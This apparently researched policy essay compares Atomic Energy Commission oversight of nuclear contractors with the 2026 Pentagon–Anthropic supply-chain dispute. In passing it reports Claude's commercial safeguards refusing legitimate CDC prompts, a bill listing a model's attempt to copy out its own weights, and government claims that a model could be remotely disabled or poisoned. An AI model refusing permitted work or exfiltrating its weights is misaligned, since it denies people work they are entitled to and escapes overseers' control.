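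The definition of Restricted Data included power production, so it covered much of the engineering behind civilian reactors as well as bomb designs. When the U.S. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it kept the category and made it a crime to unlawfully receive, tamper with or disclose such data.

Congress also wrote in the 1946 Act that the government should encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, because scientific progress depends on a free exchange of ideas and criticism. The Commission therefore had to keep deciding which subjects it could release information about.

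The Commission also restricted what publishers could print, even when they had no contract with it. In 1950 Scientific American was printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe when the Commission demanded cuts. The magazine removed the passages, and the Commission had 3,000 already printed copies burned. The publisher, Gerard Piel, protested that the information was already public.

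In a letter introducing its third semiannual report, the Atomic Energy Commission (1948) told Congress that it could not publicly describe a number of important parts of the program. The joint committee could ask for more in private, but other members of Congress and the public had to rely on what the Commission chose to release.

### Closed sites and investigated workers

A company that wanted a Commission contract had to agree in writing to keep restricted data from its employees until the FBI had investigated them. The FBI reported on each person's "character, associations, and loyalty". "Associations" could include friends, relatives and past memberships. The Commission then decided whether giving that person access would endanger national security. General Electric could choose its own engineers, but it could not assign one to plutonium work if the Commission objected.

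The investigations covered production workers as well as scientists if their jobs gave them access to restricted data. By the early 1960s the contractors had more than 128,000 employees in the program, but not all of them needed clearance, because some jobs involved no such data.

The sites had fences, guards and passes, and at first the controls also covered whole towns. Visitors could not enter Oak Ridge freely until March 1949, or Los Alamos until 1957. The Commission owned the houses in these towns and in Richland, near Hanford, so a worker who lost a clearance could lose a home as well as a job.

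### The union at Knolls

In the fall of 1948 the Commission told General Electric not to recognize the United Electrical Workers at Knolls, the government-owned laboratory that the company ran near Schenectady. The union already represented workers at General Electric's main plant in the city, so the company would normally have expected to bargain with it at Knolls too. Time reported that the Commission had also barred the United Public Workers from atomic projects and suspected both unions of having Communists among their leaders.

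Background investigations could not remove this worry. The Commission could deny a machinist it distrusted access to restricted data, but a union's national officers could call a strike or pressure members without such access.

The leaders of both unions had refused to swear that they were not Communists. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 required this oath from the officers of any union that wanted to use the government's labor board. Philip Murray, the president of the CIO, the labor federation to which both unions belonged, protested against the Commission's decision. Time noted that Murray disliked Communists, but he objected that the Commission was penalizing the unions while the CIO was still challenging the oath's constitutionality in court. The Supreme Court upheld the oath in 1950.

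The United Electrical Workers sued General Electric and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. On May 24, 1949, federal judge Letts dismissed the case, *United Electrical, Radio & Machine Workers of America v. Lilienthal*, in a few sentences (Letts, 1949). He held that the Atomic Energy Act authorized the Commission's action and left the matter to its discretion, so the court would not interfere. He also found no substantial constitutional question and no adequate claim that the Commission had acted arbitrarily. The court therefore never examined whether the union's leaders were a danger to the laboratory.

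In 1948 the Commission said its general policy was not to intervene in its contractors' labor relations, but it made an exception for security. At Knolls, for example, the Commission decided which union General Electric could not bargain with, even though General Electric employed the people who worked there.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was much less deferential when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic on security grounds in 2026. It found that the government's only remaining concern specific to Anthropic was distrust of the company. The court judged this inadequate and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Another court has upheld a designation under a different law, so a supplier still cannot count on winning such a case.

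### What the Pentagon checks at an AI firm

The Pentagon's security rules mainly protect its own information. A company needs a facility clearance before it can handle classified material, and employees who will see the material need their own clearances. Before granting a facility clearance, the government normally clears the company's senior managers and examines whether foreigners own or control the company.

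Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's restrictions on military use were in force at the time, and the Pentagon did not then treat them as a security risk.

The government checks computer systems separately. In June 2025 the General Services Administration and the Pentagon authorized Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5 and for the "High" level of FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services. The court describes these as the highest cloud certifications for unclassified information, including sensitive information that the government does not release. They do not cover classified work. For that, Claude ran on systems that Palantir and Amazon had already gotten accredited.

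Most of an AI firm's ordinary work does not require these approvals. An Anthropic researcher who trains commercial models and never handles classified material does not need a clearance. The researcher's discoveries are not government secrets either, even if they would be useful to a foreign army.

Government and public products can also differ. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models dedicated to national security users. Anthropic can detect some harmful activity on the commercial version of Claude as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything or change the model's behavior.

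The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into this difference in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Civilian safeguards can interfere with legitimate government work, especially on subjects such as dangerous diseases.

Anthropic cannot see Claude Gov's risk scores. If Claude makes a serious mistake on a classified network, the company may learn of it only if the Pentagon reports it.

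### What the law requires for weights

Congress came closest to a federal rule on protecting weights in the annual defense authorization act that became law in December 2025. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the secretary of defense to write a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI systems the Pentagon acquires. The Pentagon must then use its purchasing rules or a similar measure to make its AI contractors follow the framework.

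The framework covers a system's weights, source code, training data and details of the methods used to develop it. It must give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements should provide protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

But the section applies only to systems that the Pentagon acquires. A newly trained model that the firm has not yet sold to the Pentagon appears to be outside it, even though a foreign intelligence service would probably want that model most. It is also unclear whether a model counts as "acquired" when the Pentagon pays for access and the firm keeps the weights. The section might indirectly protect some commercial models if a firm uses the same weights or development systems for its commercial and Pentagon customers.

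The section's provisions on personnel are weaker. It requires the Pentagon to address insider threats within its own workforce but does not expressly require background checks for a contractor's researchers. The secretary could include such checks in the rules for contractors, but must weigh their security benefit against how much they would slow AI development.

Congress asked for a progress report within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, but set no date for the rules to take effect. The rules are supposed to build on existing programs where possible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how well contractors protect sensitive Pentagon data. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that the Pentagon suspended the next phase of that program on July 13, four months before it was due to begin. The suspension weakens one of the programs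 Congress expected the Pentagon to use, though it does not cancel the AI framework.

President Donald Trump's two main AI security measures of June 2026 rely on cooperation. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on their ability to carry out cyber operations. The order does not require firms to guard their model weights, and it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. Its main conditions on confidentiality and insider risk apply to the models that developers share with the government.

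Three days later the president signed *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a memorandum that gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The government may help these companies vet staff, secure data centers and learn about foreign threats. It can therefore offer AI firms some of the protection that the Commission imposed on its contractors, but the firms can decline it.

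California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, but lets each developer choose its own level of protection. The law also requires developers to report some security incidents, but they must report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury.

Two Senate bills would give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, lists incidents at companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon, including stolen weights, foreign agents among the staff, and a model's attempt to copy out its own weights. It also lists credible evidence of an attempted theft, so its list is much broader than California's. According to Vincent's *Bipartisan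 Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026), a bipartisan bill from October would combine new reporting requirements with voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Both bills, like the 2025 act, apply to companies through their contracts with the Pentagon.

### How far each system reaches

The Commission's secrecy rules applied to Restricted Data wherever it was, including in a university, a private laboratory or a magazine's printing plant. The Pentagon's rules apply through the contract, so they cover the staff and systems that an AI firm uses for government work but not its commercial business.

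| | Nuclear contractors under the Commission | AI firms supplying the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| What is secret by law | Weapons, fissionable material and atomic power, unless the Commission released the data | The government's classified information |
| Whose background the government checks | Anyone with access to restricted data | Staff who handle classified information |
| What the public can use | Nothing from the weapons plants | Commercial versions of the models |
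| Who decides how to protect unreleased work | The Commission | Mostly the firm |

A public product also creates a risk that guards and fences cannot remove. Competitors can put huge numbers of questions to a commercial model and train their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The president's memorandum lists malicious distillation among the threats the new partnerships should address. A firm can look for suspicious accounts and block them, but it cannot hide the model's answers from customers and still offer the product. The Commission did not face this risk with plutonium because it did not sell plutonium to the public.

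### Should the government require more?

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration already treats AI as a strategic asset. Critics of the present rules argue that the government should therefore not leave its protection to companies. A firm pays for better security itself, but if someone steals its best model, much of the damage may fall on the country. The firm therefore has too little reason to spend as much on security as the public would want.

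The theft of a single unreleased model could also close most of the gap between American and Chinese AI, if the American lead is as short as some estimates suggest. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article written after the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek, cites estimates that China was only seven to ten months behind.

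Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In testimony in April 2026, Lohn (2026) described hacking as one of several methods China uses to acquire American technology, along with buying data from brokers and intercepting it in transit. Better network security would therefore block only some of these methods. This supports the argument for checking staff and suppliers too, although the government's own poor record weakens the case for relying on it to protect the technology.

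*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, objects that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It would have the government set hazard levels for AI, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities, and require stronger safeguards at each higher level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies.

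The main objection to going as far as the Commission did is that secrecy slows research. Normally only American citizens can hold a security clearance, but AI laboratories recruit from all over the world. If every researcher on an advanced model needed a clearance, the firms would lose many of the people who built their lead. Vetting is also slow. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

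The nuclear program had trouble with scientists too. Hewlett and Duncan write in *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history, that the agency did little in its early days to convince most outside scientists that it could create a good climate for basic research. Secrecy may have been one reason, but scientists were also unhappy with how the Commission organized its laboratories. The weapons program succeeded anyway, but it had a state monopoly and a guaranteed budget. A commercial AI firm that could not publish, recruit abroad or sell its best work would have trouble raising money.

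Another objection is that secrecy hides failures, and the critics' own evidence supports it. The policy proposal cites "one disclosure after another of models behaving dangerously" and warnings from whistleblowers. The public knows about these cases because companies and employees could speak about them. If research on advanced models were Restricted Data, an employee who described the same behavior to a newspaper might be committing a crime.

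The new federal process already has some of this problem. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the safety measures the White House was working out with AI companies remained confidential. By October the administration still had not published its framework for releasing models, even though the models it concerns may be on sale to anyone. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or even who had access to the framework.

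These objections apply more strongly to making the whole field secret than to requiring better protection for weights. A firm can restrict who may copy its weights while still publishing research and reporting dangerous behavior. The government could require background checks only for the fairly small group of employees who can copy the weights. This rule would not stop researchers from taking valuable knowledge of how to train a model to a competitor, but it would cover the critics' main worry, the theft of a finished model before its release.

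## Who decides what the technology may be used for

Even when guards and clearances limit a technology to authorized people, the government and its supplier can disagree about what those people may use it for. The Commission's contractors had no contractual say over use. Anthropic insisted on a narrow say, and the Pentagon responded by excluding the company from its supply chain.

### How nuclear contractors tried to influence policy

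Under the 1946 Act, the president controlled production and could order the Commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. In 1948 the National Security Council confirmed that only the president would decide whether to use the weapons in a war. Military planners chose the targets. General Electric agreed to make plutonium at Hanford, but the government never needed the company's approval for the weapons that contained it.

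The government sometimes asked executives for advice. On June 1, 1945, the committee that advised on the atomic bomb met senior executives from DuPont, Westinghouse, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman to ask how long the Soviet Union would need to build similar plants. The same day, the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan without warning.

Scientists at the contractors' laboratories tried harder to influence policy, but the government overruled them on the largest questions. In June 1945 a group at the University of Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb before using it on Japan. In July another physicist there, Leo Szilard, collected about 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to order an atomic attack unless Japan had first learned the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. The petition went through Army channels,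 and Truman apparently never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

In October 1949 the Commission's General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out program to build a hydrogen bomb. Most commissioners agreed, but in January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue. In 1954 the Commission refused to restore Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing that examined his advice on the hydrogen bomb at length. The majority cited his character and associations, and historians still argue about whether they were punishing him for his opinions. Two courts have disagreed over a similar question about Anthropic.

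Scientists who offered the government a new weapon or better control of existing ones had more success. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence campaigned for the hydrogen bomb and a second weapons laboratory, and the Commission opened Livermore in 1952. Around 1960 Harold Agnew of Los Alamos visited allied air bases in Europe and was alarmed to find a lone young soldier guarding American nuclear bombs. He and Donald Cotter, an engineer at Sandia, promoted a coded lock that would keep a weapon from working without authorization. President John F. Kennedy ordered such locks for weapons in Europe in 1962. But in 1963 Teller could not stop the Senate from approving a partial ban on nuclear tests.

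These scientists relied on reports, petitions, personal access and a working device. None of them could forbid a use by invoking a clause in an operating contract. The government held the codes to the locks that Sandia designed. A company that objected to the work could decline it, as DuPont had wanted to, or leave.

### Anthropic's two limits

By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for defense work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the undisputed facts in the August 2026 judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could identify a target and launch a strike by itself.

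The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December until early March.

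On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand a general rule. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to include "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. Under this standard, a supplier cannot forbid any military use that the law allows.

Amodei gave mainly technical reasons for the limit on weapons. He told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He made his case publicly in a long essay in January and a New York Times interview on February 12.

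Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

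That law mainly gives defense orders priority. It is unclear whether the government could use it to rewrite a company's terms of sale or to make it retrain a model that refuses a task. The Pentagon did not carry out this threat, so the courts did not have to decide the question. But the district court later treated the contradiction between the two threats as a point against the government.

On February 26, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, writing that Anthropic could not in good conscience do so. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but he wrote that some uses were beyond what the technology could do "safely and reliably".

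At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which, read literally, barred them from buying Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

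Agencies began complying within hours. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories that once belonged to the Commission, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

Michael wrote the formal justification, a four-page risk assessment, on March 2, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft and said they were "very close". Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day.

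The government later described the designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that defense contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The department said they could even use it, under a general license, to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

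Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The court noted that more than a hundred business customers had told the company they were worried about being associated with it.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it had kept three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and automating high-stakes decisions about people. The first two sound almost the same as Anthropic's limits.

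The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than the company's summary of the red lines, especially on weapons. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy requires senior officials to review such weapons and people to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, but it does not ban the weapons. Anthropic's limit would have applied even where the law and Pentagon policy allowed the use.

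OpenAI said its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the terms by changing its own rules. After criticism, OpenAI also announced stronger wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with commercially purchased data. The new wording brought OpenAI's position closer to Anthropic's on surveillance than on weapons.

OpenAI also planned to rely on technical safeguards. It said it would run its models in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems, and involve employees with security clearances. In an internal memo obtained by the press, Amodei dismissed the reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticizing a rival that had just won business his company had lost. But outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's claims, because the government blacked out the oversight section of the contract.

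According to press accounts, Google's agreement describes the system as not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives the company no veto over lawful government decisions. Under these terms, Google could point out that the Pentagon was misusing its model but could not stop a lawful operation. xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard in February and did not publicize comparable exceptions.

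Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. Senior Pentagon officials could still fairly say that Anthropic's main competitors had accepted terms it refused.

### Contract terms, trained refusals and remote control

A developer can limit the use of its model in three quite different ways, and much of the argument over Anthropic confused them.

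A contractual limit on use, such as Anthropic's rule against mass surveillance, depends on the customer keeping its promise. If the Pentagon broke the rule, Claude would not necessarily stop working. Anthropic could not see officials' prompts, so it would have to learn of the violation another way and then complain, sue or end the contract.

During training, a developer rewards some responses and discourages others until the model tends to decline certain requests. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the second case, the D.C. Circuit describes how Anthropic trained Claude to refuse to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude on a "constitution", a document of general principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. The tendencies that result from this training are part of the model's weights, so they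 are present even when a contract permits the use.

A company that runs a model on its own computers normally has remote control of it and can watch, change or shut it down after delivery. But the district court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or disable the models on Pentagon systems. Those models were static, and updating one meant replacing it completely with a new version. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies first tested the new version on prompts that imitated real work, and the Pentagon then decided whether to install it.

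Michael's assessment had relied heavily on a warning that Anthropic might remotely disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The government offered no evidence of how the company could do this, and later stopped pressing the claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. By the time of the judgment, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

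Claude's trained refusals gave the government a better argument, and the D.C. Circuit relied on them. The circuit court noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The district court record describes one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble with the commercial version. The district court found no sign that the agency suspected malice. The episode is weak evidence about the version of Claude built for national security work.

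Accepting "any lawful use" would not have removed this risk, because a model's tendency to refuse comes from training and is harder to remove than a contract clause. It may also appear only in situations that nobody thought to test. The same risk applies to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which also refuse some requests. The disputed version of OpenAI's contract calls for minimal refusals, which suggests that at least some officials understood this.

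### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Congress had provided a different way to challenge each. On March 9, Anthropic sued in California, where it won, and in Washington, where it lost.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
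| What that party might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Did Anthropic fit? | No | Yes |
| Was it punished for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did it have a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

The law in the California case arose from a concern in 2010 that foreign suppliers might hide defects in military equipment. Judge Rita Lin concluded that it covers secret acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. She saw no reason to infer that a company that insists on its terms will turn to sabotage. Many technology suppliers could put something harmful into an update if they wanted to.

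The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires. Before designating a supplier, the secretary must determine that less drastic measures are not reasonably available and tell Congress which ones the department considered. Hegseth stated that none were reasonably available but discussed no alternatives, not even simply to stop buying Claude. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment of Anthropic came from Michael, who was negotiating against the company at the time.

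The D.C. Circuit applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the text of which is broader because it covers risks from anyone and includes manipulation as well as sabotage. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Katsas cited Claude's built-in restrictions and a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. The dispute had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as needed.

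The two courts heard different accounts of that dispute. In the California record, an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented on the operation to a software vendor, and the evidence did not show whether the comment was about ethics, law or whether Claude could do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection. The appeals court was more willing to let the Pentagon judge how worrying the episode was.

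The judges in Washington had already shown this deference on April 8, when they refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that in May, Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks apply equally to the models that replaced Claude.

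Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the 2018 law did not authorize the Pentagon's action, so she did not need to decide whether it violated the Constitution, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticizes the majority's reading of the law, arguing that it relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own statements about the threats it had in mind point the other way. CCIA, a technology trade group, worries in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might count as a supply chain risk. CCIA had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, so it was not neutral.

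The two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from almost the same events. In the passage that Reason reproduces, the appeals majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it contracts, and the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted only when the company finally refused the "all lawful uses" term.

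The district court thought Anthropic's public criticism explained the punishment better than its refusal did. The private negotiations had been polite, and no one in the Pentagon had recorded a security concern in the two years Anthropic's limits had been in force. Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" the day after Amodei's public statement. Michael complained in his assessment about Anthropic's conduct in the press, and he still thought a deal was near after writing it.

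The timing doesn't show whether the government was reacting to Amodei's refusal of the contract term or to his criticism, because his February 26 statement contained both. The scale of the response is better evidence. A customer that disagrees with a supplier over a contract term has reason to stop buying the product, and perhaps to keep it out of subcontractors' work on the same systems. But it has no obvious reason to stop the supplier's unrelated business with other companies. Hegseth's February 27 order stopped that business too, and the government admitted in court that no law authorized that part of the order.

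The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law, so its ruling does not uphold the ban on all commercial dealings or the president's order to every agency, both of which the California district court also considered. The two courts do disagree on whether the Pentagon owed Anthropic a hearing before it acted. The 2018 law normally requires advance notice but allows a delay for urgent national security reasons. The D.C. Circuit found that prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough, while the district court saw no emergency that justified acting first.

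On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, supported the request in court filings, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

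By November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for predicting what it will do in a case about military purchasing in wartime. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands until the full court acts.

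In March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic. The government appealed that order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, on April 2, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final judgment still leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from someone else.

### Elected control and the right to refuse

Neither court decided whether a supplier should be able to limit military uses of AI. Lin wrote in her March order that this was a public policy question and not one for her court, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The D.C. Circuit came closer to taking a side, saying that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

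The Pentagon's argument starts with democratic accountability. Voters elect the president, who appoints the secretary of defense, and Congress writes the laws that bind both, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. If a supplier can forbid a use the law allows, someone voters cannot remove makes part of a military decision. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their tools will work. The Pentagon concludes that it must be free to use a model for any lawful purpose.

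Joel Thayer made this argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration. AFPI filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Thayer argued that a company may criticize the government or refuse its business, but should not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

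The argument is strongest where the military depends on a product. An army that has built its planning around one model cannot replace it quickly, and a supplier's objection in the meantime could lead to deaths. Michael stated in the California case that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to depart from one of the limits. If so, a company executive would have been answering an operational question, possibly during a crisis. But Anthropic was offering a way to get an exception, and the Pentagon could have planned to use something else for such work.

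"Veto" is otherwise a misleading word for what Anthropic wanted. The company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two kinds of work, but it could not prevent the military from doing that work with another model or without one. Democratic control of the military also does not require punishing a supplier, because the president keeps his authority over the armed forces if the Pentagon chooses a different one.

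Anthropic argues first that a seller is free to decide what it will provide. It also says that a developer knows how its model fails, and that Claude was not reliable enough for one of the uses it ruled out, killing people without human supervision. The other was surveillance, which Anthropic says may be legal today only because nobody could previously analyze so much information about so many people. On this view, the law is too permissive to serve as the only limit, so a responsible company should refuse these uses until the technology or the law improves.

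The Pentagon can check the claim about reliability, because it tests each model before installing it. If a later version of Claude performed well enough, Anthropic would lose this reason for its limit on weapons. The claim about surveillance is harder to resolve by testing because it is a political judgment about what Congress should have prohibited. A company's executives have no special authority to make that judgment, but they can reply that they are only declining to take part, as people with moral objections often decline work that is legal.

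A company's power to limit how the military uses its models depends largely on how easily the Pentagon can buy elsewhere. If several companies sell comparable models, one company's refusal has little effect on the military. If one company were far ahead, or if all the leading companies imposed the same limit, private executives could in effect set military policy. The May 2026 agreements with eight companies made the first situation more likely and gave the Pentagon less reason to treat Anthropic's refusal as a threat.

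The Atomic Energy Commission depended on its contractors at least as heavily as the Pentagon depends on AI firms, but the plutonium they made would work in any weapon the president approved. Anthropic's training still influences how Claude responds after the Pentagon receives it, so a contract alone cannot give the Pentagon the same freedom to choose how the technology is used.

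## What happens when a contractor leaves

A company can stop doing government work it dislikes. DuPont, General Electric and Union Carbide each stopped running large nuclear plants, and another company took over the buildings, equipment and much of the staff. When the Pentagon expelled Anthropic in 2026, it had to remove the company's product from its systems and find a replacement.

### Handing over a nuclear plant

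DuPont left Hanford in September 1946, about a year after Japan surrendered. Its departure was expected, because the company had said during the war that it was working only for the war effort. General Electric received a plant in poor condition, but it did not have to build or buy anything because the government owned the reactors and the patents from DuPont's work. Workers could change employers without leaving their government-owned houses in Richland. But DuPont's engineering organization, which the Army had badly wanted in 1942, went back to the chemical business.

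General Electric's own departure took much longer. In January 1964 the company and the Commission announced that they had "mutually concluded" that other contractors should take over, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's annual report to Congress (1965). They expected the change to take several years. GAO's *Assessment of Pension Benefits for Contractors' Employees in Hanford, Washington* (1981) attributes the decision to General Electric alone. President Johnson also announced cuts in plutonium production in January 1964, and the Commission planned to shut three Hanford reactors in the first half of 1965. General Electric was by then selling reactors to utilities, so it no longer needed a government contract to stay in the nuclear industry.

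The Commission worried about the local economy because about 75 percent of jobs in the area were at the plant or depended on it. It split General Electric's work into six parts and judged bidders partly on what other business they would bring to the area. Battelle, a research institute from Ohio, took over the laboratories in January 1965. The Commission also let Battelle use them for private research, which Battelle planned to expand to about $20 million a year.

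The Commission and General Electric each set up an office to manage the transfer, and they handed over the work one part at a time. General Electric was to keep the newest reactor until it had proved the reactor worked. By March 1, 1966, a little over two years after the announcement, other companies had replaced General Electric everywhere on the site.

Many employees stayed on under new employers. The United States Testing Company, a private firm despite its name, took over radiation protection and expected to hire all 22 people who had done that work for General Electric.

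Pensions were harder to transfer. General Electric's plan gave workers a permanent right to a pension after 15 years, or after 10 if they were at least 45. Those who left sooner got back only their own contributions with interest. The Commission created an annuity plan for them, and those who joined could count their General Electric years toward qualifying for the new employer's pension. About 80 percent of 2,100 eligible workers joined. The others kept their refunds and had to start again toward qualifying for a pension. Hanford's unions were still complaining about lost benefits in 1980, but GAO found that the new companies' pensions were generally comparable to what General Electric would have paid.

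Union Carbide left Oak Ridge because it had concluded that the nuclear work did not fit well with its main businesses. In *Union Carbide's Last 20 Years in Oak Ridge*, Wilcox (2013) recalls a management dinner in the fall of 1982 at which a company official announced that Union Carbide would resign its contracts for the three Oak Ridge installations and the Paducah plant. The news stunned Wilcox and other longtime employees. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the plants, held a competition in 1983, and Martin Marietta took over on April 1, 1984.

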